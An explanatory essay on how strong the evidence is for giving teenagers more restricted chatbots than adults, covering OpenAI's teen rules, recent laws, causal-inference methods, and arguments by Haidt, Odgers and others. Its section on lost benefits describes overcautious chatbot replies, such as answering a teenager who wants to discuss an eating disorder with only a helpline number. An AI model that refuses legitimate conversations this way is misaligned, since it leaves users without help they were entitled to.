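# How strong is the evidence for giving teenagers a more restricted chatbot than adults?

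## What the restrictions are and what would have to be true for them to help

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. In a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of American teens used chatbots and 28% used them almost daily, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Since late 2025, several companies have changed how their chatbots respond to users under 18, and governments have begun to require such changes. Most of the new rules are age-specific restrictions, which make a chatbot refuse, soften or withhold something because the user is, or seems to be, below a set age. Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports these restrictions, partly because most of it comes from social media rather than chatbots.

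Suppose a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old each ask ChatGPT for a 1,000-calorie-a-day plan to lose ten pounds. The adult can expect a meal plan, probably with a warning that 1,000 calories is very low. The teenager should not get a plan, because OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) sets a minimum rule for under-18s that a chatbot should not reinforce harmful body ideals through appearance ratings or "restrictive diet coaching". A reply that follows the rule would leave out the calorie target, talk about eating in general terms, and suggest talking to a parent or a doctor.

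Suppose an adult and a teenager each ask ChatGPT to play the boyfriend in a romantic story. It can do this for the adult but should decline for the teenager, because OpenAI's rules for minors exclude immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy even when nothing graphic happens, as CDO Magazine reported. That wording doesn't cover a third-person love story about two invented characters, so the rule is narrower than a ban on all romance for teenagers.

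### The rules now in force

OpenAI's rules for minors are in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In December 2025 it added Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teen safety first, encourage offline relationships and support, avoid both talking down to teens and treating them as adults, and be open about what to expect. The first is the strongest because it applies "even when it may conflict with other goals", which means the company accepts some loss of usefulness. The principles call for extra care on self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

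A rule for minors requires a way to identify them. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birthdate to an identity document. In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction, in which a statistical model estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the age of the account, the times of day when its user is active, patterns of use, and the age the user gave. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings, so some adults will get them too, at least for a while. Those adults can remove the settings by verifying their age with a selfie through an outside identity service.

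On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined these measures into a product called ChatGPT for Teens. It is a teen mode, meaning a set of prompts, filters, settings and interface features for accounts that the company treats as belonging to minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system judges them to be under 18. In addition to the older limits on content, OpenAI wants the chatbot to avoid romantic talk, avoid making teenagers emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) notes that the chatbot is also not supposed to use terms of endearment. Parents can set quiet hours, during which the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and can receive alerts in some high-risk situations. A good part of the product steers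 students away from copying homework answers and towards working through the problem, which has nothing to do with harm in the usual sense.

OpenAI is still changing its rules. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized its entire Model Spec around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The day after the revision, OpenAI announced more limited answers for teens on weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other developers six ready-made policies for models that filter content, including one on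 harmful body ideals and one on romantic or violent roleplay.

Other companies have chosen different tools. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with its AI characters. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT* (Dicki, 2026) describes Meta's tools as a sign of an industry-wide shift. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, went much further and barred minors, also in October 2025.

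The United Kingdom has announced the strictest plan of any government. In June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would be the first to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic roleplay. General chatbots would stay open to teenagers but would have to check that a user is over 18 before enabling sexually explicit features. According to *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), by the law firm CMS, critics object that a rule based on a product's main purpose misses general companion apps, where users can build a romantic character themselves.

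California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not forbid romantic roleplay as such, so OpenAI's own rule is stricter.

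Many other states followed, and JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states during 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot legislation, and 10 of the new laws had provisions specific to minors. JCOTS found that several states focused on minors because a White House executive order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. The number of laws with provisions for minors is therefore a poor guide to how strong lawmakers thought the evidence was.

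### Four kinds of restriction

These rules limit different things, and a study that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

| Restriction | Examples | What the evidence would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Content | No restrictive diet coaching, no sexual roleplay | This material does harm, apart from the time spent and the state the user was already in |
| Design | No terms of endearment, no implied feelings, regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI | The same conversation does less harm without the feature |
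| Time | Quiet hours, break reminders | Harm rises with hours of use or with use at night, and teenagers do something better with the time |
| Access | The UK plan, Character.AI's bar on minors | The service as a whole leaves minors worse off than they would be without it |

A study finding that teenagers who use chatbots for four hours a day sleep badly would give some support to quiet hours, but none to a ban on diet plans, which take two minutes to read. A study showing that diet plans trigger disordered eating would support the ban but not quiet hours. It also would not justify keeping a 17-year-old off the service altogether when a filter could remove the plans.

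The line between content and design restrictions is sometimes blurred. A ban on calling a teenager "sweetheart" restricts words, but its purpose is to change what sort of relationship the user thinks they are in. British education officials have written similar rules for suppliers to schools. Under these rules, as CMS describes them, developers should not imply that a product has emotions or personhood, and should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand". Other design rules don't restrict wording. For example, OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* includes one that turns off infinite scroll by default for teenagers in Sora, its video app.

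Companies tend to release these measures together. ChatGPT for Teens launched with new limits on content, a less human manner, study tools and time controls. If its users were happier a year later, a simple before-and-after comparison could not show which part had helped.

### The chain of claims

For an age-specific restriction to help, five things have to be true:

1. The exposure (the diet plan, the romantic roleplay, the late-night hours) causes harm.
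2. It harms minors more than adults, or society owes minors more protection from the same harm.
3. The rule actually reduces the exposure.
4. What users do in its place is no worse.
5. The benefits they lose are smaller than the harm they avoid.

The empirical case for an age-specific rule depends on the claim that the restricted content harms minors more than adults. If crash-diet plans hurt 30-year-olds as often as 15-year-olds, that would be a reason to withhold them from everybody, unless adults have a right to run risks that a company should not let a child run. Many people believe they do, and no experiment can refute them. But that is a moral argument, and anyone who relies on it should either drop the claim that teenage brains are especially vulnerable or defend it separately. Whether minors are harmed more is still an open question, because JCOTS found documented emotional harms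 among both adults and minors and only limited research on minors.

To reduce exposure, the system has to identify a user as a minor and then block the restricted content. In a hypothetical case where age prediction catches 80% of minors and the filter then stops 80% of the diet plans they ask for, the rule stops 64% of the plans, and less if the teenagers most determined to get one are also the best at getting round the rule. At least one outside test of the actual product was discouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, although ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up.

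A restriction can do more harm than good if it leads users to switch to a riskier service, which is called substitution. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 teenagers' crash-diet conversations, 20 of which would have led to an eating disorder. Some of the teenagers give up, and the rest go to an unfiltered chatbot or a pro-anorexia forum, where the risk is 30 in 1,000. If half of them switch, the rule prevents five cases on average (15 instead of 20), but if all of them switch, it adds ten (30 instead of 20). The rule does net harm if more than two-thirds switch. A study of ChatGPT alone would miss this because it would record 1,000 fewer bad conversations however many teenagers switched. The concern has some basis, since CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors, smaller developers set up services to attract the teenagers it had turned away.

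How much teenagers would lose depends heavily on the kind of restriction. OpenAI says teenagers benefit from ChatGPT's explanations of school topics such as photosynthesis and its pronunciation help in more than 61 languages. A ban on romantic roleplay would leave those benefits intact, while an access restriction would remove them all. Overcautious responses fall in between, such as when a teenager wants to talk about an eating disorder and gets a helpline number instead of a conversation.

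A restriction can be worthwhile even if one of the conditions it depends on is only weakly met, as long as the others are strongly met. For example, a very small risk of very grave harm may justify a restriction that takes almost nothing away from its users. But a restriction will not help if any condition fails completely, such as when a filter does not block the content it targets.

### The evidence OpenAI gives

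OpenAI mostly appeals to developmental science in general terms. When it announced age prediction, it referred to the academic literature on child development and to known differences between teenagers and adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation, but it named no study. Its policies for developers rest on what it calls a careful review of existing research on those differences, again without details. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles. In a statement that OpenAI published, the association's chief executive encouraged "developmentally appropriate precautions" and a more protective approach for younger users. The statement is professional advice to be careful and does not report any measurement of the harm from a romantic story.

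Nearly all of this evidence is about whether minors differ from adults, and very little is about whether the restricted conversations cause harm. If 15-year-olds are more impulsive than 30-year-olds, a crash-diet plan is plausibly riskier for them, but we still don't know whether it hurts one reader in ten or one in ten thousand. OpenAI provided two more specific kinds of evidence when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. It has started to publish tests of how its models perform against its standards for under-18s, which help show whether the restrictions reduce exposure. It also linked to research on how people learn, which supports the study tools but does not address self-harm or romance.

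In its European blueprint, OpenAI contrasts chatbots with social media, which it says companies designed to capture attention, and asks lawmakers to keep the two legally distinct. If OpenAI is right, the large literature on social media and teenage mental health, a common defence of these rules, applies less well to chatbots, and the case for restrictions has to rely more on research into chatbots themselves. That research is still at an early stage. JCOTS found little scientific evidence of general, population-level causal connections between chatbot design features and emotional harm, but a growing body of evidence that use and harm are correlated.

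### How studies measure harm

Most of the argument is about whether correlations are causal, and following it requires a few statistical ideas. The numbers in the examples are invented.

Suppose researchers give teenagers a questionnaire on low mood, scored from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely scores spread around that average. If it is 10 and the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of teenagers score between 30 and 50. An *effect size* is how large a difference is, often given in SDs so that readers can compare studies that use different questionnaires. If chatbot users average 42 and non-users 40, the difference is 2 points, or 0.2 SD. The size of a difference is separate from how certain we are that it exists. A study with a million participants could establish beyond doubt a difference of 0.02 SD, which no parent would notice,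 while a study with forty could easily miss a difference of 0.2 SD.

A *correlation* (r) runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variance explained. If hours of chatbot use and low mood correlate at 0.1, use accounts for 1% of the variance in mood between teenagers. Critics of restrictions like to express the relationship this way, which makes it sound negligible. The same correlation means that a teenager whose use is one SD above average scores, on average, 0.1 SD worse on mood, which here is one point.

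Effects on rare and serious outcomes are easier to grasp as a *risk difference*, which is how many more people per 100 have the outcome in one group than in the other. Suppose the worst-scoring 10% of teenagers count as depressed. If something worsened everyone's mood by 0.2 SD, about 14% would be past the same cutoff, a risk difference of 4 per 100. This is one reason people can disagree about whether the same small effect matters.

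None of these figures shows what caused what. *Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Depression affects 30% of the lonely teenagers and 5% of the others, whether or not they use chatbots. Half of the lonely teenagers use a companion chatbot, compared with one in eight of the others. As a result, 17.5% of users have depression, compared with about 8% of non-users, so the chatbot appears to double the risk even though it has no effect.

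*Reverse causation* here means that poor mental health leads to more chatbot use. Suppose 20 teenagers in 100 become depressed before any of them has tried a chatbot. Ten of those 20 then start using one, and so do eight of the other 80. A later survey would find depression in 10 of 18 users and in 10 of 82 non-users. Surveying the same teenagers several times helps to establish whether depression or chatbot use came first, but it doesn't remove confounding.

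The best remedy for both problems is a *randomised trial*, which assigns people to conditions by chance. Randomly assigning the 1,000 teenagers to the ordinary chatbot or a teen mode would put about 100 lonely ones in each group. If low mood scores after eight weeks average 40 with the ordinary version and 39 with the teen mode, then either the teen mode or luck produced the one-point gap, and statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone is to produce a gap that large. Trials are poor at detecting effects on rare events. If one teenager in 10,000 attempts suicide during those eight weeks, a trial of this size will most likely record no attempts, whatever the chatbot does.

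When researchers can't run a randomised trial, they may be able to use a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event such as a law or a staggered rollout determines who gets the restrictions. Suppose one country gets a teen mode in January and its neighbour does not. By June, a measure of low mood has stayed at 42 in the first country and risen from 40 to 41 in the second. The estimated effect is a one-point improvement, provided that low mood would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. That assumption is the main one to question. OpenAI's rollout of age prediction may allow a study of this kind. It began in January 2026, but in May the company still described the feature as coming to the EU soon. For more than three months, similar teenagers who had not given their real age could therefore face different rules depending on where they lived.

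A *meta-analysis* pools many studies into one estimate and gives the more precise ones more weight. Three studies of 100, 400 and 500 people that find effects of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 SD have a plain average of 0.15, but weighting by size lowers it to about 0.10. Pooling reduces the role of luck but doesn't correct a flaw that the studies share. If all three failed to separate the effect of loneliness from that of the chatbot, the pooled estimate has the same error but looks more precise.

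## The case for restricting now

People who want restrictions now think lawmakers can act before researchers agree on what causes what. The fullest version of their argument is about social media. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) present it as a trial, with exhibits, witnesses and the reader as the jury. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, wrote *The Anxious Generation*, a book on the risks of social media to adolescents. Zachary Rausch is his colleague at the university. They say they are arguing for the prosecution, and they urge readers to read their critics as well.

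### Is it safe, and did it cause the trend?

Haidt and Rausch separate two questions. The *product safety question* asks whether social media is reasonably safe for the adolescents who use it today. The *historical trends question* asks whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries. Researchers could establish that social media is unsafe for adolescents without knowing whether it was a major cause of that rise.

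Haidt and Rausch accuse technology executives of responding to the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers by disputing whether it changed adolescent mental health across the population. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the US Senate that a National Academies of Sciences report did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level. Haidt and Rausch reply that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals. Only the safety question applies to chatbots, which came too late to have affected adolescent mental health in the 2010s.

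"Safe" here means that ordinary use neither substantially raises young users' risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harms. Ordinary use of social media is heavy, at nearly five hours a day for the average American teenager.

### Seven lines of evidence

Their evidence comes in seven lines:

1. Surveys of young people
2. Surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
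3. Company documents and statements by insiders
4. Studies that compare heavy and light users at one point in time
5. Studies that follow the same people over time
6. Randomised trials in which people cut down on social media
7. Natural experiments, mostly on the arrival of fast internet

Haidt and Rausch read all seven lines of evidence as signs of harm. They call the first three testimony and claim that these alone are enough to show that the platforms are unsafe. Most of the academic dispute is about the last four, which mainly relate hours of use to mood.

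That is a strong claim, because people are often wrong about what makes them ill. Haidt and Rausch answer that social media is more like a food allergy than like cancer, because some of its effects appear within minutes and users have many chances to notice that more time on it makes them feel worse. I accept that for a lost night's sleep or a pang of envy, but a depression that builds over two years is closer to the cancer case.

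In the Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch use, 25% of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it harmed their sleep. They also worked with the Harris Poll to ask Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished had never existed. Half named X, 47% TikTok and 34% Instagram, compared with 17% for Netflix. Only 15% named YouTube, though Haidt and Rausch count it as social media and it takes up about two of the five daily hours.

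Parents were harsher in a companion survey, where 62% wished TikTok had never been invented, the same share as for guns and a higher share than for alcohol. Meta's own study of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians found that 81% thought social media made their patients' anxiety disorders worse. But clinicians mostly see people who are already ill, so they can't easily judge how often healthy users become ill.

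Company documents are a different kind of evidence, and their admissions of harm carry weight because companies have good reason not to make them. One TikTok executive said that compulsive use was "baked into" the product. In Meta's research in six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies, and 22% said it made them feel better. Lawyers suing the companies chose many of the most striking quotations, and some are only an employee's opinion, so the internal surveys are better evidence.

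### Why some harms need no population study

Haidt and Rausch distinguish direct from indirect harms. A direct harm is something bad that happens to a user on the platform, such as a sexual approach from an adult, a video of real violence, or sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). An indirect harm is a gradual change in the user, such as growing depression or anxiety.

Depression has many causes, so nobody can tell from one depressed 14-year-old whether Instagram contributed. Researchers have to compare groups. But if a stranger sends a 14-year-old a sexual message on Instagram, the message is itself the harm and we know where it happened, so researchers can count such messages without a control group.

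Such events are common. Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower who had led research at Instagram, found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances there in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million adolescents a week. But 13% of 39 million is about 5.1 million, and a rate for young Instagram users may not fit a 19-year-old or somebody who only uses TikTok. Even a tenth of 5.1 million would be about half a million adolescents a week.

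Their overall estimate of more than ten million American victims a year is less certain. It draws on teenagers' reports that they lose sleep because of social media, and people sleep badly for many reasons. Estimating how many direct harms a restriction would *prevent* also still requires comparisons, since some of the strangers would move to another app.

### How sure is sure enough?

The argument on the standard of proof goes like this:

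1. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.
2. Civil courts ask only which side is probably right, known as the *preponderance of the evidence*, because neither mistake is consistently worse.
3. If a country restricts social media and it was safe all along, the main cost is that children wait to open accounts, until 16 under some proposals.
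4. If a country permits it and it was harmful, millions of children suffer more mental illness, self-harm and victimisation online.
5. The criminal standard would therefore be absurd here, and a preponderance is enough.

A 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn gives the third premise some support. College students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But on average, they would pay to have most students on their campus, including themselves, quit together. Haidt and Rausch call this a collective trap. A rule that covers everyone could help people who would lose out by quitting alone.

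Premises 3 and 4 support a lower standard than the one Haidt and Rausch ask for. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the harm from wrongly permitting it and *D* the harm from wrongly restricting it. Restricting has the lower expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. If wrongly permitting is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%. Haidt and Rausch mention the option of a lower standard in a note, calling it the precautionary principle, but don't rely on it for social media.

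By the same formula, someone who thinks wrongly restricting is three times as bad as wrongly not restricting, perhaps because isolated teenagers would lose their only friends, should want to be 75% sure before restricting. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a delay does little harm, and critics should challenge that claim.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices aimed at children, and a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had addicted a young girl, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). The verdicts decided legal claims but don't establish how often ordinary use causes harm.

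### Mistaken witnesses and satisfied users

One objection is that the witnesses may be wrong, as parents were when they blamed comic books in the 1950s. Haidt and Rausch answer that those parents were reacting to headlines, whereas today's parents see their own children's mood and sleep change after giving them a phone. But many children get a phone around puberty, when mood and sleep change anyway. Agreement between parents, teachers and teenagers is weaker evidence than it seems if they are all noticing the same coincidence or reading the same books about it.

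The other difficulty is that teenagers report benefits at least as often as harms. In the Pew survey, 74% said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63% said it gave them a creative outlet, and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch reply that a product can please most of its users and still be unsafe; for example, teenagers would probably report benefits from alcohol too.

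The survey's results on mental health support the case for restriction. Only 10% of teenagers said social media helped their mental health, while 25% of girls and 14% of boys said it harmed theirs. The results on confidence were nearly even, with 19% of all teenagers reporting a gain and 20% of girls reporting a loss.

I think the alcohol reply works for the safety question but doesn't settle what to do. We know that alcohol is dangerous from evidence other than surveys of drinkers, so the comparison assumes that the other evidence about chatbots holds up. The benefits also matter when judging a proposed rule, because the rule would take some of them away.

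### "We missed the window"

Haidt and Rausch extend the case to chatbots in *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, a November 2025 post on their newsletter, After Babel. They write that society "missed the window to act early" on social media. Scientists often take decades to agree about harms of this kind, and by then the product is part of ordinary life and hard to remove. A society that waits for agreement will act too late, so it should set limits while the product is new. Fortune (2025) reported that Haidt still had hope because AI was not yet as enmeshed in people's lives as social media.

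Many people in Congress share this view. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2025, Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told senators that the country had not acted decisively on social media and that children were suffering as a result (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reported that Senator Chris Coons later said of AI that "we have even less time".

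On April 30, 2026, the full committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act as bereaved parents watched. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of June.

The argument that lawmakers acted too late on social media, and so should act early on chatbots, assumes that social media is harmful. If it is mostly harmless, nobody acted too late. The argument also assumes that there is still time to act early on chatbots. Speaking for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, Torney (2025) told the same hearing in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly. He gave the figures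 to show urgency, but they also suggest that the time to act early is running out.

### What carries over to chatbots

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She told the senators that some of the chatbots had played romantic partners and sent him sexually explicit messages, and that an adult who sent a child such messages would be in prison. Like the argument about direct harms, her point that the messages were wrong does not depend on what role they played in his death. She asked Congress for age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

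Responsibility is arguably clearer for a chatbot than for social media, because the company's own product writes the messages. But several of the worst direct harms of social media require another person, such as a stranger who sells drugs or extorts money, and a chatbot conversation doesn't include one.

Advocates also apply to chatbots the claims that companies design for engagement and that adolescents are especially easy to hook. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a Common Sense Media report, adds some dangers particular to chatbots. The child talks to the product rather than to other people through it, usually in private, and a chatbot that always answers and rarely disagrees can create attachment faster than a human friend would. If that attachment displaces friendships, the harm could be large, but it is indirect, and establishing it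 requires the usual comparisons.

The collective trap of social media applies poorly to chatbots, because a teenager who quits a chatbot alone doesn't lose touch with friends who stay, as one who quits Instagram would. The finding that students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok is therefore little reason to think that teenagers would welcome a rule on chatbots.

Most of the seven lines of evidence are also thin or missing. The available evidence includes accounts from bereaved parents and a leaked Meta policy that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. But Haidt and Rausch concede in their post that research on chatbots is "still very sparse" and that several short studies report benefits such as less loneliness. They had already written, in their introduction to McLean's essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, that nobody yet knew how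 AI companions would shape emotional development.

To fill the gap, they add the premise that a technology that radically alters childhood should count as harmful until someone shows that it is safe. This moves the burden of proof to the company, so it is no longer the preponderance standard. Torney makes a similar demand when he compares chatbots to toys and medicines, which companies must test before selling them for children.

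The presumption is more reasonable when a rule would take away little of value. A 15-year-old loses little by being kept off an app that sells artificial girlfriends. Garcia's proposal would also remove the homework helper, and *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes the bill, argues that the act would too. Torney wants to end emotional support and mental health chats for minors on every chatbot. He calls it "false and cynical" to suggest that refusing such conversations could do harm, but he offers no evidence about what teenagers do after a refusal.

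Some advocates want different rules from those companies have mostly adopted. Haidt said of AI companions that "this is not even about the content" and rejected better moderation as the answer, so his case is for restricting access. Prinstein also said that content was not the problem, but he asked for design changes, such as frequent reminders that the chatbot is not human. Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either, which is an argument for restricting content at every age.

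The proposed age limit has shifted too. Haidt and Rausch defend a minimum age of 16 for social media, arguing that puberty is a sensitive period, while Garcia, Torney and the GUARD Act all set the limit for chatbots at 18. Torney's reason is that the brain doesn't fully mature until the mid-twenties, which would support an even higher limit. Senator Marsha Blackburn made a simpler argument for an age limit at the hearing, which was that the law already keeps children out of strip clubs and away from alcohol, tobacco and firearms.

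## The case against age rules, and the case for changing the design instead

Opponents of age limits often argue that the evidence is too weak to support treating teenagers differently. In the same breath, they often argue that chatbots and social media carry risks because of the way companies build them, so lawmakers should change the product and let teenagers keep using it. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, makes both arguments. She opposes social media bans for lack of evidence, and in Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* she calls for a "pivot" towards designing safer online spaces.

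The case against age rules is partly at odds with the case for design rules. Anyone who wants strong evidence before a government sets an age limit should also want it before a government bans chatbots from flattering users. Researchers have barely begun to study individual chatbot features.

### Odgers on causes and remedies

Since 2008 Odgers has followed thousands of children aged 10 to 14 using their phones, school records and sleep data. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, which discusses her 2026 TED talk, depressed girls in these studies used social media more, but their use did not seem to predict later depression. This pattern would appear if depression led girls to use social media more, rather than the reverse.

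Odgers also thinks the alarm about phones distracts from adults' problems. In UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*, an account of the same talk, she calls caregivers' mental health "by far the strongest predictor" of children's mental health, and points out that 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or firearms between 1999 and 2020. She would tax technology companies and spend the money on teachers, safe outdoor spaces and mental health programmes. American middle and high schools have about one counsellor for every 500 students.

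This part of her case is weaker than it sounds. The link between parents' and children's mental health is also a correlation, and parents and children share genes and a home. A large cause also doesn't make a smaller one harmless. Changing an app's settings is probably easier than curing a parent's depression, so the smaller cause could still be the better target.

Odgers's objection to bans is stronger. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* (Lind, Schueller and Odgers, 2026) reviewed experiments on restricting social media and found that they had left out the young people the bans would cover. Odgers also expects bans to push teenagers to less regulated sites and relieve platforms of the pressure to fix anything.

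### What is wrong with the research

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) make the broadest criticism of the studies themselves in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*. The group works mainly at the Oxford Internet Institute and includes the psychologist Andrew Przybylski. They examined 25 prominent reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health, all published since 2020. Results varied widely between studies, and most came from surveys that questioned people only once.

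One fault Mansfield and colleagues describe is the search for a single cause. A researcher plots teenage depression over time, looks for a technology that arrived shortly before depression began to rise, and treats the timing as evidence that the technology caused it. But economic conditions, inequality and much else changed in the same years and may confound the comparison. They also cite a study which found that the association between teenagers' social media use and their well-being did not grow stronger between 2005 and 2017.

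Another fault is the reliance on self-reported screen time. People estimate their own hours badly, and even an accurate count would not distinguish between activities. Two girls who each spend three hours a day on Instagram get the same score, even if one is messaging her friends and the other is watching videos about dieting.

Few of the studies could establish causes. Two of the meta-analyses in the group's review found that effects became smaller or more consistent as study quality rose, and associations weakened once researchers accounted for the teenagers' initial well-being. The samples also rarely included teenagers from poorer countries or from minority groups in rich ones, so an average could hide benefits to particular groups. For example, some smaller studies suggest social media is good for gay teenagers.

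Some of these faults can make social media look less harmful than it is. If teenagers misjudge their hours at random, some light users are counted as heavy users and some heavy users as light, which makes a real effect look smaller. Averaging the dieting videos with the messages from friends can also hide serious harm from the videos. Misjudged hours would exaggerate harm if unhappy teenagers overestimated their use more than others did. The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust the research, but it doesn't show that social media is safe.

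Mansfield and colleagues fear that research on AI will repeat all of this. By 2023, four in five British teenagers aged 13 to 17 were using generative AI, according to the regulator Ofcom. The easiest study to run would ask them how many hours a day they use it and compare the answers with their mood. That would be even less informative than it was for social media, because an hour with a chatbot could be spent on algebra, a romantic story or a conversation about suicide. Mansfield's group would start with interviews and observation to learn what children do, then collect records of real use with consent, and eventually run experiments that randomly assign features such as content filters.

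They want flexible, targeted regulation instead of blanket limits on age, features or time. They think age limits distract from harmful content, and they point to earlier laws that seem to have had no effect, such as South Korea's night-time ban on online games for under-16s. Because they also reject blanket limits on features, they may not support laws that dictate design.

### Three official reports and "the science"

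Politicians on both sides cite expert bodies, which disagree with one another. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, produced the report that Zuckerberg cited to the Senate. It found that published research did not support a population-level effect on adolescent health, concluded that social media could both harm and help individuals, and cautioned against strict age limits. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, found too little evidence to call social media safe enough for children and urged policies that further limit their access. The American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that social media was not inherently good or bad and focused on design.

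In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) examined how the three bodies had used research in 2023 and 2024. The bodies' 1,063 citations included 617 different journal articles, which an AI model classified from their abstracts. In an earlier trial on 25 citations, the model agreed with a human coder more than 90% of the time.

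Only four of the 617 articles, less than 1%, were cited by all three bodies. That figure overstates the mismatch, because the Surgeon General cited only 64 journal articles, and the overlap could not have gone much above 12% even if the other two bodies had cited all of them. Still, four out of 64 is only 6%, and the bodies were writing about the same question within about 18 months of each other.

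The *kinds* of research the three bodies cited were much more alike. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media, only 59 (17%) used a method that could plausibly support a causal claim, and the differences in this share between the bodies were not statistically significant after correction. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski conclude that the three bodies gave different advice because they summarised similar evidence differently.

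They found some poor summaries. The APA wrote that infinite scroll is especially risky for young people because they are worse than adults at stopping. The study it cited tracked self-control in Mexican-American teenagers and drew no conclusions about social media, scrolling or adults. The claim could still be true, but the citation doesn't support it, and design rules depend on claims like this.

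The disagreement also has a more innocent explanation. The National Academies asked whether research had shown harm across the population, while the Surgeon General asked whether it had shown safety. When the research is weak, the answer to both questions is no. Politicians who say that "the science" supports or refutes an age limit have usually already decided whether harm or safety must be proved.

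The study has its own limits. One researcher did most of the close reading, and Przybylski has taken a side in the dispute. The National Academies, whose conclusions are closest to his, did best in the study.

### How supporters of restriction answer

In his Platformer article, Casey Newton accepts that the data are mixed and the measured effects small, but he objects that Odgers passed over the direct harms, such as sexual approaches from strangers. Faulty studies of screen time and mood have no bearing on those harms.

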